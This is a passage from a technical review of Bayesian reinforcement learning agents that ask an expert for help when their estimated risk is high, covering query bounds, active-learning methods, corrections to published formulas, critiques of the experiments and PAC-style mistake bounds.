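If the transitions and observations are also unknown, the agent's observations can temporarily raise the weight of a wrong model. The limit may then fail in a single run, but it still holds on average. An answer that rules out a share s of the posterior gives the agent at least −ln(1 − s) nats of information about which model is true. (A nat is a unit of information, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question gives 0.69 nats.) Each answer therefore gives at least ξ/L nats. The agent needs ln N nats to identify one of N equally likely models, and its other observations cannot, on average, reduce what it knows. The expected number of queries is therefore at most (L/ξ) ln N. By Markov's inequality, the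 agent has at most a 10% chance of asking more than ten times that many.

If the model and the history together determine exactly what the expert will say, the information in his answer equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. No answer has a probability above 95% when the agent asks, so the entropy is at least 0.199 nats, and the bound on the expected number of queries falls from 300 to about 75 (own derivation).

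#### Rewards that can take any value

The bounds so far assume that the true rewards lie exactly on the grid. A weaker version works without this. If an action's Bayes risk is above ξ, the probability that it loses more than ξ/2 is above ξ/(2L). Dividing the range of each reward into 4L/ξ intervals gives a grid of cells, and an action's loss varies by at most ξ/2 within a cell. If an action loses more than ξ/2 somewhere in a cell, it is wrong throughout that cell. An answer therefore rules out whole cells that hold more than ξ/(2L) of the posterior, and the expected number of queries is at most

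(2L/ξ) · d · ln(4L/ξ)

The table compares the bounds in the running example, assuming that the transitions and observations are known (own derivations and calculations).

| Unknown rewards | Grid bound of 2008 | Corrected grid bound | Information bound, rewards on the grid | Information bound, any rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 175 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 120 | 351 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 102 million | 300 | 876 |
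| 130 | 10¹⁶⁹ | 10²⁰⁸ | 7,800 | 22,800 |

The grid bounds grow exponentially with the number of unknown rewards, while the information bounds grow in proportion to it. With 130 unknown rewards, even the information bounds exceed the 5,000 interactions in each run of the 2012 experiments, so they do not guarantee that the agent would stop asking within a run. In the journal version, Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that each reward takes one of a few known values. With three possible values, the information bound for 130 rewards falls to about 2,900 (own calculation).

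A more cautious threshold requires more queries. For five rewards, lowering ξ to 0.1 and refining the grid to match raises the bound from 300 to about 5,300. Increasing γ to 0.99 with ξ still at 1 raises the bound to about 2,300 (own calculations).

#### Why small dangers take many queries

The factor L/ξ in these bounds reflects a real difficulty. Suppose a robot has to pass 19 doors, and it doesn't know which one leads to a stairwell where it would lose all 20. Turning back at a safe door loses 3. At the first door, going through has a Bayes risk of 20/19 ≈ 1.05 and turning back has a Bayes risk of 3 × 18/19 ≈ 2.84, so the robot asks the expert. If the expert tells it to go on, this rules out only one of the 19 possibilities, so the robot asks again at the next door. It may need 18 queries in all.

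With 30 doors, the Bayes risk of going through the first one is only 0.67, so the robot does not ask. It begins asking at the twelfth door, when 19 possibilities are left. By then, there is a 37% chance that it has already fallen down the stairs (own calculations). The threshold limits the number of queries partly by letting the agent take many small risks without help.

#### What the bound requires

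The information bound holds only if the expert never names a wrong action and the agent knows the risks exactly. If the agent's estimates are accurate to ε and it asks whenever the lowest estimate exceeds ξ − ε, the true risk may be as low as ξ − 2ε when it asks. Replacing ξ with this value raises the bound from 300 to 374 for ε = 0.1 and to 599 for ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.5 there is no bound, because the agent may ask when one action is already best in every model, and it then learns nothing from the answer (own derivation). The same can happen under the original rule if the estimates are accurate only to ξ, as in Lemma 6.3. The number of sampled models therefore also affects how often the agent asks the expert without learning anything.

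The models don't have to be equally likely. If only the rewards are unknown and the true model has prior probability p₀, ln(1/p₀) replaces ln N. Even if p₀ is one in a billion, the agent needs at most 404 queries (own calculation), though with such a prior it may stop asking too early.

### Learners that choose their questions

The Bayes-risk agent can only ask about the situation it is in. Research on active learning studies how few questions a learner needs if it can choose them. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a method for questions with two possible answers. At each step, the learner picks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then discards those the answer contradicts. In the worst case, any method needs at least log₂ N such questions to identify one of N hypotheses, so the 3.2 million models require at least 22.

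A good split does not always exist. With the 19 doors, each question about a door separates only one possibility from the rest, so changing the order of the questions would not help. Nowak gives two conditions that together ensure a good split exists. First, any two questions must be connected by a chain of questions in which at most k hypotheses change their answer at each step. Second, there must be a mixture of questions to which every hypothesis gives each answer about equally often. The number c* measures the imbalance of the best mixture, from 0 when it is perfectly balanced to 1 when some hypothesis gives the same answer to every question.

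These conditions work together. If most hypotheses answer yes to one question and no to another, and only a few change their answer at each step in between, there must be a question along the way on which they are almost evenly divided. The learner then needs at most

ln N / ln(1/λ), with λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}

questions, rounded up. In the best case, with c* = 0 and k = 1, this comes to 37 for the 3.2 million models (own calculation).

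*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extends this to asking an expert for the right action. The learner knows how its actions change the state and has a finite list of N possible reward functions. It asks what to do in a state where the reward functions disagree strongly, or in one of two neighbouring states between which the predicted action changes abruptly. It finds the right reward function with probability at least 1 − δ after (1/r) ln(N/δ) queries, where the rate r depends on how evenly the questions split the reward functions and how reliable the expert is. With a nearly perfect expert and good questions, r approaches 1/4, and finding the right one among 3.2 million reward functions takes about 72 queries (own calculation).

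| Method | Queries for 3.2 million models |
|---|---|
| Any method with two possible answers | At least 22 |
| Generalized binary search, best case | At most 37 |
| Its extension to expert actions, best case | About 72 |
| Bayes-risk agent, only rewards unknown | At most 292 |
| Reward-grid bound of 2008 | At most 3.2 million |

The best cases are out of reach for many problems. The 72-query figure requires k = 1, which means that at most one reward function changes its recommended action at each step of the chain. A chain of 26 states has 25 steps, and every reward function that doesn't recommend the same action everywhere must change at one of them. At most 25 such reward functions can satisfy the condition, plus one for each action that could be recommended everywhere (own derivation), so a list of millions of reward functions is far too long. An agent in a POMDP faces many more distinct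 situations, because each belief about the state counts as one, but it cannot put itself into any belief it wants to ask about.

#### Learning only what the decision needs

Binary search also tries to identify the exact model, even though the agent only needs to know what to do. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example with n equally likely hypotheses, where the learner only has to find out whether the last one is true. Each test checks one hypothesis. Testing the last hypothesis would be enough, but binary search may check the others first, and then it needs n/2 tests on average.

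Their own method groups the hypotheses by the decision they lead to. It then chooses the test expected to rule out at least one hypothesis in the most pairs from different groups, with pairs weighted by probability. The expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times that of the best possible strategy, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For 3.2 million equally likely hypotheses, this factor is 31 (own calculation).

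The Bayes-risk agent avoids the waste in the example because it ignores differences between models that have little effect on its current decision. But it looks only one decision ahead. Golovin and colleagues found that such greedy methods, including one that always picks the test with the highest immediate value for the decision, can perform very poorly. A greedy learner has no reason to start with a test that is useless by itself, even if combining it with a second such test would settle the decision.

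*Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Tosh, Tec and Tansey, 2022) uses a measure close to the Bayes risk. It defines the distance between two models as the loss from relying on one when the other is true, and chooses questions that reduce the average distance between two models drawn from the posterior. This average equals the expected loss of a learner that relies on a model drawn at random from its posterior. Tosh, Tec and Tansey tested the method on records from a cancer drug screen, aiming to find drugs that are toxic to particular cell lines but safe for most others. After 10% of the experiments, the learner ranked a drug of this kind above another drug 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a method that maximises information about everything and 60% for random experiments.

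Their lower bounds suggest that a factor like L/ξ is hard to avoid. If good questions are rare and ordinary ones shrink the average distance by less than a fraction ρ, the learner has to ask at least 1/(2ρ) questions, even if the expert makes no errors. For ρ = 0.05, that is 10 questions (own calculation). The learner can ask fewer only by searching through many candidate questions for a better one. If the answers are noisy, one term in the upper bound of Tosh and colleagues grows with 1/ρ² instead of 1/ρ.

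### Mistaken answers

If the expert sometimes errs and the errors are independent, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. For an expert who is wrong 30% of the time, Nowak's formula requires 166 repetitions of each of the 37 questions to make all the majority answers correct with 95% probability, or about 6,100 queries in total (own calculation). A better method is to lower the weight of hypotheses that disagree with an answer instead of discarding them, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues do. Nowak shows that the number of queries then again grows only in proportion to ln N.

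The method for expert actions also changes weights in this way, but its proof requires the learner to overestimate the expert's error rate. If an expert names the best of five actions 70% of the time, the learner has to assume that the expert is right only 43% of the time, which raises the number of queries from 72 to about 230 (own calculation).

With two possible actions and an expert who is wrong 30% of the time, the information argument shows that an answer gives the Bayes-risk agent at least 0.016 nats, compared with 0.199 without errors, so the bound rises from about 75 to about 940 queries (own calculation). The agent also has to know the error rate. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) derives lower bounds for any strategy with noisy answers and finds that learning goes through two phases, each with its own term in the bounds. The formula for expert actions similarly adds ln N,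 for singling out one model from many, to ln(1/δ), for becoming sure of it.

Repeating a query doesn't help if the expert makes the same mistake every time. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls such errors persistent, unlike measurement errors, which average out. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that independent errors effectively reduce to the error-free case, while persistent errors were still much less understood. Golovin and colleagues deal with persistent errors by adding copies of each hypothesis with some of its answers changed. If exactly one answer will be wrong, each hypothesis has one copy per test, and the learner only has to identify the group of copies that contains the truth. This works if any two hypotheses differ on at least three tests.

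A user who misunderstands what the robot can do is likely to keep making the same errors. The Bayes-risk agent counts each repetition as new evidence, so it may soon become confident in the wrong model and stop asking. A small number of queries therefore does not by itself mean that the agent has learned the task.

### Testing whether more experience is enough

Theorem 6.6 concerns the agent's experience rather than the expert's answers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the speed of learning depends too much on the problem for a general formula, so they give a procedure that checks whether k more interactions would be enough to make queries rare. They intend the procedure only for analysis, not for use on an actual agent.

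Each interaction adds to the counts of the agent's Dirichlet distributions. Once the counts are large, the sampled models hardly differ, so the agent rarely needs to ask, even if the average model still drifts. To check whether k more interactions bring the probability of a query below p, the procedure has four steps:

1. Add k imaginary interactions to the counts, spread evenly, and sample models from the resulting posterior. Lemma 6.3 gives the number of models.
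2. Replace p with p″ = p(1 − 2(1 − δ)) to allow for errors in the estimated risks.
3. Draw more than (27/4) ln(1/δ_q)/p″³ state beliefs uniformly at random, where δ_q is the failure probability of the test.
4. Compute the Bayes risk at each belief. If the share of beliefs with a risk above ξ is less than p″, accept k.

#### Errors in the formulas

The symbol δ changes meaning between the first two steps. In Lemma 6.3 it is the probability of failure, 0.05 in the running example. That value gives p″ = −0.9p, and no share of beliefs can be below a negative number. The formula makes sense if δ is the probability of success, 0.95, which gives p″ = 0.9p. If δ remains the probability of failure, the correct formula is p″ = p(1 − 2δ) (own derivation).

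The proof of this correction also assumes that errors at different beliefs are independent, but the procedure uses the same sampled models at every belief. If the sample lacks a dangerous model, the estimated risk is too low wherever that model matters. A designer can guard against this by dividing δ by the number of beliefs. For 480 beliefs, this raises the number of sampled models from 600 to about 1,800 (own calculation). A designer who only wants to predict how often the agent will ask needs no correction, because the agent uses the same kind of estimate to decide whether to ask.

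The number of beliefs in step 3 comes from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far the share found in a random sample can stray from the true share. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write the failure probability as

δ_q = exp(−n p′ε²/3), with p′ = p − ε

where n is the number of beliefs, and choose ε = 2p/3 to make n as small as possible. Substituting this gives n = (81/4) ln(1/δ_q)/p³, so the printed factor of 27/4 is too small by a factor of 3. With p and δ_q both at 0.05 and no correction for estimation errors, the printed formula requires about 160,000 beliefs, and the corrected arithmetic about 485,000 (own calculations).

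Both numbers are far larger than necessary. In this form of the Chernoff bound, ε has to be a fraction of the true share, but the proof uses the absolute difference between two shares, which is much smaller. With the correct ε, if the true share is at least p, the probability that a sample of n beliefs has a share below p/2 is at most exp(−np/8). This gives n = 8 ln(1/δ_q)/p, or 480 beliefs, and the designer accepts k if fewer than 12 of them have a risk above ξ. If the designer instead accepts k only when no belief in the sample has a risk above ξ, 59 beliefs are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is less than 0.05 (own derivation).

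The margin between p/2 and p is essential. If exactly 5% of all beliefs have a high risk, the proportion in a random sample will be below 5% about half the time, however large the sample is. The proof includes such a margin, but the procedure compares the sample proportion directly with p″.

#### Evenly spread experience

Doshi-Velez and colleagues call the even spreading of counts in step 1 conservative because it makes the posterior as uncertain as possible. This is true of the possible outcomes of a single action in a single state. For example, ten further observations leave the agent most uncertain if they are divided evenly between two outcomes.

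Across different states and actions, the opposite is true, and spreading experience evenly leaves less uncertainty. Suppose two actions each have two possible outcomes and the agent starts with a flat prior for both. If it tries each action 10 times, the standard deviation of each unknown probability falls from 0.29 to 0.14, assuming even outcomes. If it tries one action 20 times, the other stays at 0.29. The total entropy of the posterior is −1.12 nats in the first case and −0.84 in the second (own calculation). A real agent tends to repeat the actions it considers good and may never try most of the others, so the test gives it evenly spread experience that it is unlikely to have.

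Spreading the imaginary data evenly also changes the agent's beliefs. If every action leads to every state equally often in that data, the sampled models come to resemble an environment in which actions have no effect on the next state. A wrong action there loses at most one step's reward, so the Bayes risk cannot exceed 1. In the running example, where ξ = 1, a large enough k would pass the test even if the real environment were full of stairs (own derivation).

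#### Uniformly drawn beliefs

The state beliefs in step 3 are also unlike those the agent will have. With 26 states, a uniformly drawn belief has about an 8 in 10 million chance of putting more than half its weight on any one state, so even 160,000 such beliefs would probably not include one in which the agent is fairly sure where it is (own calculation). An agent that is doing its task well may be fairly sure of its state most of the time. The test also uses one belief for all models, while the real agent has a separate state belief for each model, and differences between these beliefs can add to the risk.

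Even a correct result would not limit the total number of queries. If the agent asks with 5% probability at every step, it will ask about 250 times in 5,000 interactions. The 2008 version concludes that k is an upper bound on the number of remaining queries, but that bound covers only the queries the agent makes during the k interactions.

A designer could avoid the problems with counts and beliefs by simulating the agent itself. In each run, she would draw a model from the posterior, let the agent learn in it for k interactions while a program plays the expert, and check whether the agent asks at the next step. If it doesn't ask in any of 59 independent runs, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a query at that step is below 5%, assuming the prior is right (own derivation). This takes far more computation per sample than the published test, because the agent must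 keep sampling and solving new models throughout each run.

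## What the experiments show about the bounds

Doshi-Velez and colleagues could compare their rule with the Bayes-optimal policy on only one small problem, a dialogue task with four possible reward levels. The Bayes-risk agent did about as well as the optimal policy. An optimal policy that could not query the expert earned a similar median reward, but its results varied much more from run to run, so the queries mainly prevented bad runs.

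### The 2008 experiments

The main 2008 experiments used four standard problems in which the transitions, observations and rewards were all unknown. In the smallest, Tiger, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and has to open the other door. The researchers compared three agents:

- The active learner updated its models from its own actions and observations and queried the expert when the risk was too high.
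- The passive learner updated its transition and observation probabilities in the same way but never queried the expert.
- The non-learner kept its first set of sampled models and never queried the expert.

None of the agents observed any rewards. They started with between 50 and 200 sampled models, depending on the problem, and the planner used 500 belief points and 25 backups. The expert was a program that had solved the true model with 1,000 to 5,000 belief points and 250 backups, and the researchers treated its policy as optimal. The table shows how far each agent's average reward fell short of the optimum.

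| Problem | Active learner | Passive learner | Non-learner | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 2 |
| Shuttle | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Gridworld | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 | 26 |
| Hallway | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57 |

The active learner had the smallest shortfall on every problem. Its shortfall was smaller than the next-best agent's by 28% in Tiger, 35% in Gridworld, 80% in Shuttle and 92% in Hallway (own calculation). The passive learner's shortfall was larger than the non-learner's in Tiger and about three times as large in Gridworld. Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that the passive learner had to use models that were still wrong to guess which states it had visited, and its update method could settle on a poor solution.

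These figures are hard to interpret without the number of queries. An agent that asks at every step follows the expert, so it has almost no shortfall apart from the penalty for asking, even if it has learned nothing. Neither paper makes clear whether the reported rewards include that penalty. Without extra help, the active learner in Hallway kept asking at nearly every step, so the shortfall of 0.08 comes from the version in which the researchers told it which states could follow which. They considered this reasonable because a map of a new environment may be easier to obtain than a model of how the robot moves.

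### The 2012 experiments

For the journal version, Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested an active and a passive learner on six problems with between 2 and 26 states. Each agent started with 50 models drawn from a flat prior and drew new ones every 100 interactions. Each query carried a penalty of 1, and the agent assumed the expert was wrong 30% of the time. A run lasted 5,000 interactions, enough for a near-optimal policy to complete roughly 170 to 500 tasks (own calculation). The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

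The active learner's average reward stayed fairly steady in most problems, at first because the expert told it what to do and later because it had learned enough to act alone. The number of queries generally fell over the run. This is consistent with the theorem that the total number of queries is finite, though no finite run can confirm it. The query counts include queries the learner was forced to make when all models had low weights, so they do not show how often the risk alone was too high.

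By the end, the active learner's reward was 60 higher than the passive learner's in Tiger and 125 higher in Gridworld. The differences in 2008 were 17.4 and 80.6, though the journal version gives 16.4 for Tiger, which does not match the 2008 table. Doshi-Velez and colleagues credit their new inference method for the increase, but they had also changed the prior. The 2008 prior gave even the passive learner some information about the true transitions and observations. The new, flat prior did not, which may account for part of the increase. In Shuttle, the passive learner nearly caught up by the end.

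Performance also dipped occasionally during learning. Doshi-Velez and colleagues link the dips to problems such as Shuttle and Bulkhead, which require specific sequences of moves, but they could not determine the exact cause. The dips matter because the risk threshold is supposed to protect the agent throughout learning. The sampled models may sometimes have led to the same wrong action, which would have made the computed risk too low to trigger a query to the expert.

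Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that the agent could learn the transitions and observations of larger problems, but learning the rewards from queries alone started to become intractable.

### How far the experiments fell below the formulas

The researchers used 200 models for Shuttle in 2008 and 50 for every problem in 2012, although they calculated that the sampling formula required over 3,000. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so it is at least 3.9 times as large as intended with 200 models and at least 7.7 times with 50. If the intended error is 1, the bound for 50 models allows an action with an estimated risk of 1 to have a true risk of 8.7, even with a perfect planner (own calculation).

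For some of the problems, even 3,000 models seems far too low. In the usual version of Tiger, the agent earns 10 for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the wrong one. With γ = 0.95, an allowed error of 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7 million models (own calculation).

An agent can do well with far fewer models than the bounds require because it only needs to rank its actions correctly. It evaluates all the actions with the same sampled models, so an unrepresentative sample often shifts their values in the same direction and leaves the ranking unchanged. The decision to ask the expert is more sensitive to sampling error because it depends on the size of the risk. Overestimating the risk hardly affects the agent's reward if the penalty for a query is small, since the expert then supplies the right action.

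Doshi-Velez and colleagues also tested the planner separately on two of the problems, Network and Gridworld. They varied the number of belief points and backups, with 250 runs of 75 steps for each setting. Rewards were much lower with 10 belief points or 5 backups, but about 200 points and 25 backups were enough for good performance. They measured only the rewards, not the accuracy of the values from which the agent computes its risk. Good rewards don't show that these values are accurate, because a planner that stops early can underestimate permanent losses and still choose the right action in most situations.

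### Why good averages don't test the guarantee

The guarantee limits how often the agent misjudges its risk, while the experiments report average rewards. An average can stay high even if the agent occasionally makes a disastrous mistake, especially when every task restarts.

Ten runs are also too few to reveal rare failures. If 1 run in 20 failed, all ten runs would still succeed 60% of the time. Ten clean runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 clean runs (own calculations).

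Tests in which nothing goes wrong can establish more about risk if a disaster requires several separate steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an AI agent attempts each stage of a dangerous task and fails every time. In its four-stage example, ten failures at each stage are enough to show with 97.5% confidence that the probability of completing the task is below 1%. This bound holds for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only for up to 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A robot can fall down the stairs after a single mistake, so ten runs without a fall give a much weaker bound on its risk.

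Their result also requires the chance of success at each stage to stay below a fixed limit, whatever happened in earlier stages. The Bayesian agent may violate a condition like this, because it can repeat the same mistake until it draws new models.

Testing the guarantee would require drawing a new true model from the prior for every run. The guarantee is an average over the prior, and each test problem has one fixed true model, so more runs on the same problems would not be enough. Knowing the true model, the researchers could compute the actual loss of every decision and check whether the average loss matched the agent's estimates. With a flat prior, the models drawn would mostly be random environments, very different from a benchmark with a clear structure, such as Gridworld. The good results on these benchmarks are therefore some evidence that the method tolerates a poor prior, but they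 don't check the method's probabilities.

The simulated expert also made the task easier. It was probably far more reliable than the agent assumed, so the agent trusted it too little. This slows learning but is fairly safe. Nobody tested the more dangerous case of an agent that trusts a mistaken person too much.

### Newer experiments with a stated limit

More recent papers often state their limits, but the experiments below involve easier learning problems or control something other than the risk of each decision.

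*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a proper test of the bounds, using a 10×10 grid where the true rewards are drawn from the learner's own prior. By step 50, when its actual loss had reached zero, the learner also assigned a probability of at least 90% to a loss below 0.1. The experiment's 16 random environments are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 17%, but not that it is below the stated 10% (own calculation). The learner can see the state, knows the dynamics and asks all its questions before it has to act.

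The gap between theory and practice is even larger here than in the older experiments. For a 100-state grid with four actions, the paper's general bound on the expected number of queries is at least 21 billion for any discount factor (own calculation). However, this bound is for basic PAC-EIG, and the experiment used the weighted version.

Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, tested a different rule on simulated robots. After completing a run, their learner asks what the expert would have done in states far from any the expert has already labelled. The cutoff for "far" is a distance that most states visited by the initial policy fall within, and the designer chooses what share of those states fall beyond it. The learner matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer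 queries than DAgger, a method that asks about every state the learner visits.

The designer's setting here controls the expected share of queries but does not limit the risk. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this control is approximate, because the learner visits different states as its policy changes. They also found that updating the threshold for each new policy was counterproductive, because it kept the query rate roughly constant instead of letting it fall. The learner queries the expert after the run, so the answers cannot prevent a mistake during it.

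Other methods limit harm directly. *CORA* (2026) concerns agents that operate mobile apps. The designer collects examples of proposed actions, each with a risk score and a label for whether it would be harmful. The agent may act alone only when an action's score is below a threshold. The designer chooses this threshold so that the rate of harmful actions taken without help stays below a set limit on average. For a limit of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 examples, even if the threshold catches every harmful action among them (own calculation). The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior over models, but it assumes that new cases resemble the examples. It also counts every harmful action equally, whereas the Bayes risk gives more weight to larger losses.

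*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a known safe policy in place of an expert. Data from that policy determine how far a new policy may depart from it without exceeding the user's risk limit. The experiments range from question answering to biomolecular engineering. The method needs no expert queries, but someone has to supply a safe policy first.

*CASEL* (2026) comes closest to the Bayes-risk rule. Its agent, which uses software tools, decides whether to execute an action or seek approval by multiplying the estimated probability of an error by the estimated harm. Ranking actions by this product rather than by uncertainty alone halved the average risk of the executed actions. In the tests of the threshold rule, the true average risk of the executed actions never exceeded the chosen limit.

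The limit on harm over a whole run was less reliable. With a budget of 0.04, the harm from actions that the agent executed without approval exceeded the budget by 10%, and with a budget of 0.08 it did so by 2%. The proof behind the budget requires the estimated risk at each step to be at least as high as the true risk, but on 54% of the executed steps it was lower. About half of the harm came from steps on which the system had intervened, and the budget did not cover those steps. The Bayes-risk rule also leaves out harm that follows a request for help.

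## Counting the steps on which a Bayesian learner is far from optimal

An agent without an expert has to learn from its own mistakes, and there are many bounds on the number it makes. Most are for easier problems than the one Doshi-Velez and colleagues studied, because the agent sees the state and usually knows the rewards, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

In this field, sample complexity means the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than a reference policy. This number depends heavily on the reference policy.

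### Two reference policies

Let sₜ be the agent's state at step t, and Aₜ the way it will behave from then on, including what it does with anything it learns later. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in a Markov decision process) if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V^Aₜ(sₜ) ≥ V*(sₜ) − ε

on all but a limited number of steps. Both values are for the true environment, and V* belongs to its optimal policy. The limit must be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the horizon, which is either a fixed number of steps H or 1/(1 − γ).

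Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, replaced the optimal policy with the Bayes-optimal one. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, called the resulting property PAC-BAMDP, after the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent's state includes its model posterior bₜ. The condition becomes

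V^Aₜ(sₜ, bₜ) ≥ V*(sₜ, bₜ) − ε

again with probability at least 1 − δ and on all but a polynomial number of steps. The values are now averages over the model posterior, and V* belongs to the Bayes-optimal policy. An agent can't match the optimal policy at once because it lacks the data. It can't match the Bayes-optimal policy exactly because the computation is too hard.

A Bayes-optimal agent can make infinitely many PAC-MDP mistakes and no PAC-BAMDP mistakes. Suppose a robot has a familiar option that gives a reward of 0.75 per step and an untried one that always gives either 1 or 0. It assigns a probability of 0.1 to the untried option giving 1. With γ = 0.95, always using the familiar option has a value of 15. Trying the other option once and then keeping the better one has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 15 = 14.8, so the Bayes-optimal robot never tries it. If the untried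 option does give 1, the robot's value is 5 below the optimum at every step. With ε = 1, every step then counts as a PAC-MDP mistake and none as a PAC-BAMDP mistake (own calculation).

### Bounds from optimism

Most algorithms with such guarantees are optimistic. They overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried, so they either earn a lot or learn something. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), plans with the average transition probabilities under the model posterior and adds a bonus to the reward of each action:

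β / (1 + n(s, a))

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, plus the counts in its prior. The proof for a horizon of H steps sets β = 2H² and works as follows:

1. One more observation changes the average transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. The bonus is large enough to cover everything the agent could gain from such changes within H steps, so its planned value is never below the Bayes-optimal value.
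2. After 4H³/ε tries, the bonus is small. The agent stops updating that part of its posterior, and the pair of state and action counts as known.
3. If the agent will probably meet only known pairs in the next H steps, its planned value is nearly correct. Since the plan is also optimistic, the agent's policy is close to Bayes-optimal.
4. Otherwise the agent has a fair chance of reaching an unknown pair and learning about it. This can happen only a limited number of times before every pair it can reach is known.

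The theorem allows O(|S||A|H⁶/ε² · log(|S||A|/δ)) mistakes. Kolter and Ng compared this with a typical PAC-MDP bound of the time, which grew with |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³, but pointed out that the two bounds count mistakes relative to different policies.

The PAC-MDP algorithm MBIE-EB uses the same kind of bonus but divides β by √n, because the error of an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. BEB's bonus falls much faster because it only has to cover what the agent might still learn within its horizon. Kolter and Ng proved that this faster decrease rules out a PAC-MDP guarantee for BEB. Their example has one option that pays 1 with probability 3/4 and another that always pays slightly less than 3/4. An agent whose bonus falls faster than 1/√n has a more than 15% chance of abandoning the first option for good after bad luck, even though that option pays more on average.

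How much this matters depends on β. With H = 20, the theorem sets β = 800, and the example takes about 14 million tries with a difference of only 0.00006 per step. With β = 2.5, which worked best in the paper's simulations, it takes 133 tries and the difference is 0.019 per step (own calculations).

Araya-López and colleagues later reported errors in the proof of the BEB bound. After discussing the errors with Kolter and Ng, they described them as repairable but did not list them. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)* (2012), by Araya-López and the same two colleagues, gives a new proof for discounted rewards that no longer requires the agent to stop updating its posterior.

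#### BOLT

Their own algorithm, BOLT, is optimistic about transitions instead of rewards. For each action, it finds the next state with the highest estimated value and adds η imaginary transitions to that state to its counts before planning. Suppose an action has a total count of 10, including 2 transitions to the goal. With η = 72, the agent plans with a probability of 74/82 = 0.90 instead of 0.20. If the counts are 1,000 and 200, the probability rises only to 0.25 (own calculation). BOLT can't raise a probability above 1, whereas BEB's bonus can be thousands of times the largest real reward. But each planning update in BOLT takes |S| times as much computation.

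Araya-López and colleagues proved that BOLT with η = H is PAC-BAMDP for a flat Dirichlet prior. H is now the number of steps the agent plans ahead, chosen so that everything later is worth at most ε/2. In the running example, with ε = 1, that is 72 steps. The table compares the bounds for 26 states and 5 actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. (The last column is this report's own calculation, with H = 20 in the first two rows.)

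| Bound | Reference policy | Number of mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEB, H steps | Bayes-optimal | \|S\|\|A\|H⁶/ε² | 8 billion |
| Typical PAC-MDP bound in 2009, H steps | Optimal | \|S\|²\|A\|H⁶/ε³ | 216 billion |
| BEB, discounted | Bayes-optimal | \|S\|\|A\|H⁴/(ε²(1 − γ)²) | 1.4 trillion |
| BOLT, discounted | Bayes-optimal | \|S\|\|A\|H²/(ε²(1 − γ)²) | 270 million |
| Lower limit for PAC-MDP, discounted | Optimal | \|S\|\|A\|/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 1 million |

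The two discounted upper bounds seem too low by a factor of H. One visit to an unknown pair can account for up to H mistakes, because the agent may have been heading there for H steps. Kolter and Ng's proof includes this factor, but the later proofs omit it. Including it raises BOLT's figure to about 19 billion (own derivation).

The last row comes from *EUBRL*. In the hardest environments of this size, any PAC-MDP algorithm needs on the order of a million steps, while a run in the 2012 experiments by Doshi-Velez and colleagues lasted 5,000 steps. This lower bound does not apply to the Bayesian count, which is zero for the Bayes-optimal policy.

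In practice the algorithms work best with much less optimism than the theorems require. Araya-López and colleagues tested BEB and BOLT on a chain of five states with a flat prior. Over 1,000 steps, BEB earned 343 with β = 1 but only 165 with β = 150. BOLT earned 290 with η = 7 and 279 with η = 150, the value its theorem requires. A planner with no added optimism earned 230. They concluded that BOLT does better with the parameters from the theory, but their table only goes up to β = 150 for BEB, whose theorem would require β = 45,000 here (own calculation).

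A strong wrong prior also harmed BEB in Kolter and Ng's simulations. The prior's counts shrink the bonus, so the agent explores less even when its model is bad.

### Covering states, posteriors and actions

Counting how often the agent tries each action in each state doesn't work if the states are continuous, because the agent never visits the same state twice. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) instead covers the space of states, model posteriors and actions with sample points. The method requires the number of possible models to be finite.

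To value a new combination, the algorithm looks up the k nearest points. It takes the value of each one, adds a bonus proportional to its distance, and averages the results. If there are fewer than k points close enough, it adds the new combination to its collection. The theorem says that the policy is within 7ε/(1 − γ) of Bayes-optimal on all but

(2Qmax/ε) · (kN + log(2/δ)) · log(Rmax/ε)

steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. Qmax is the largest possible value, and N is the covering number of the combinations the agent can reach. The required k itself grows with 1/ε².

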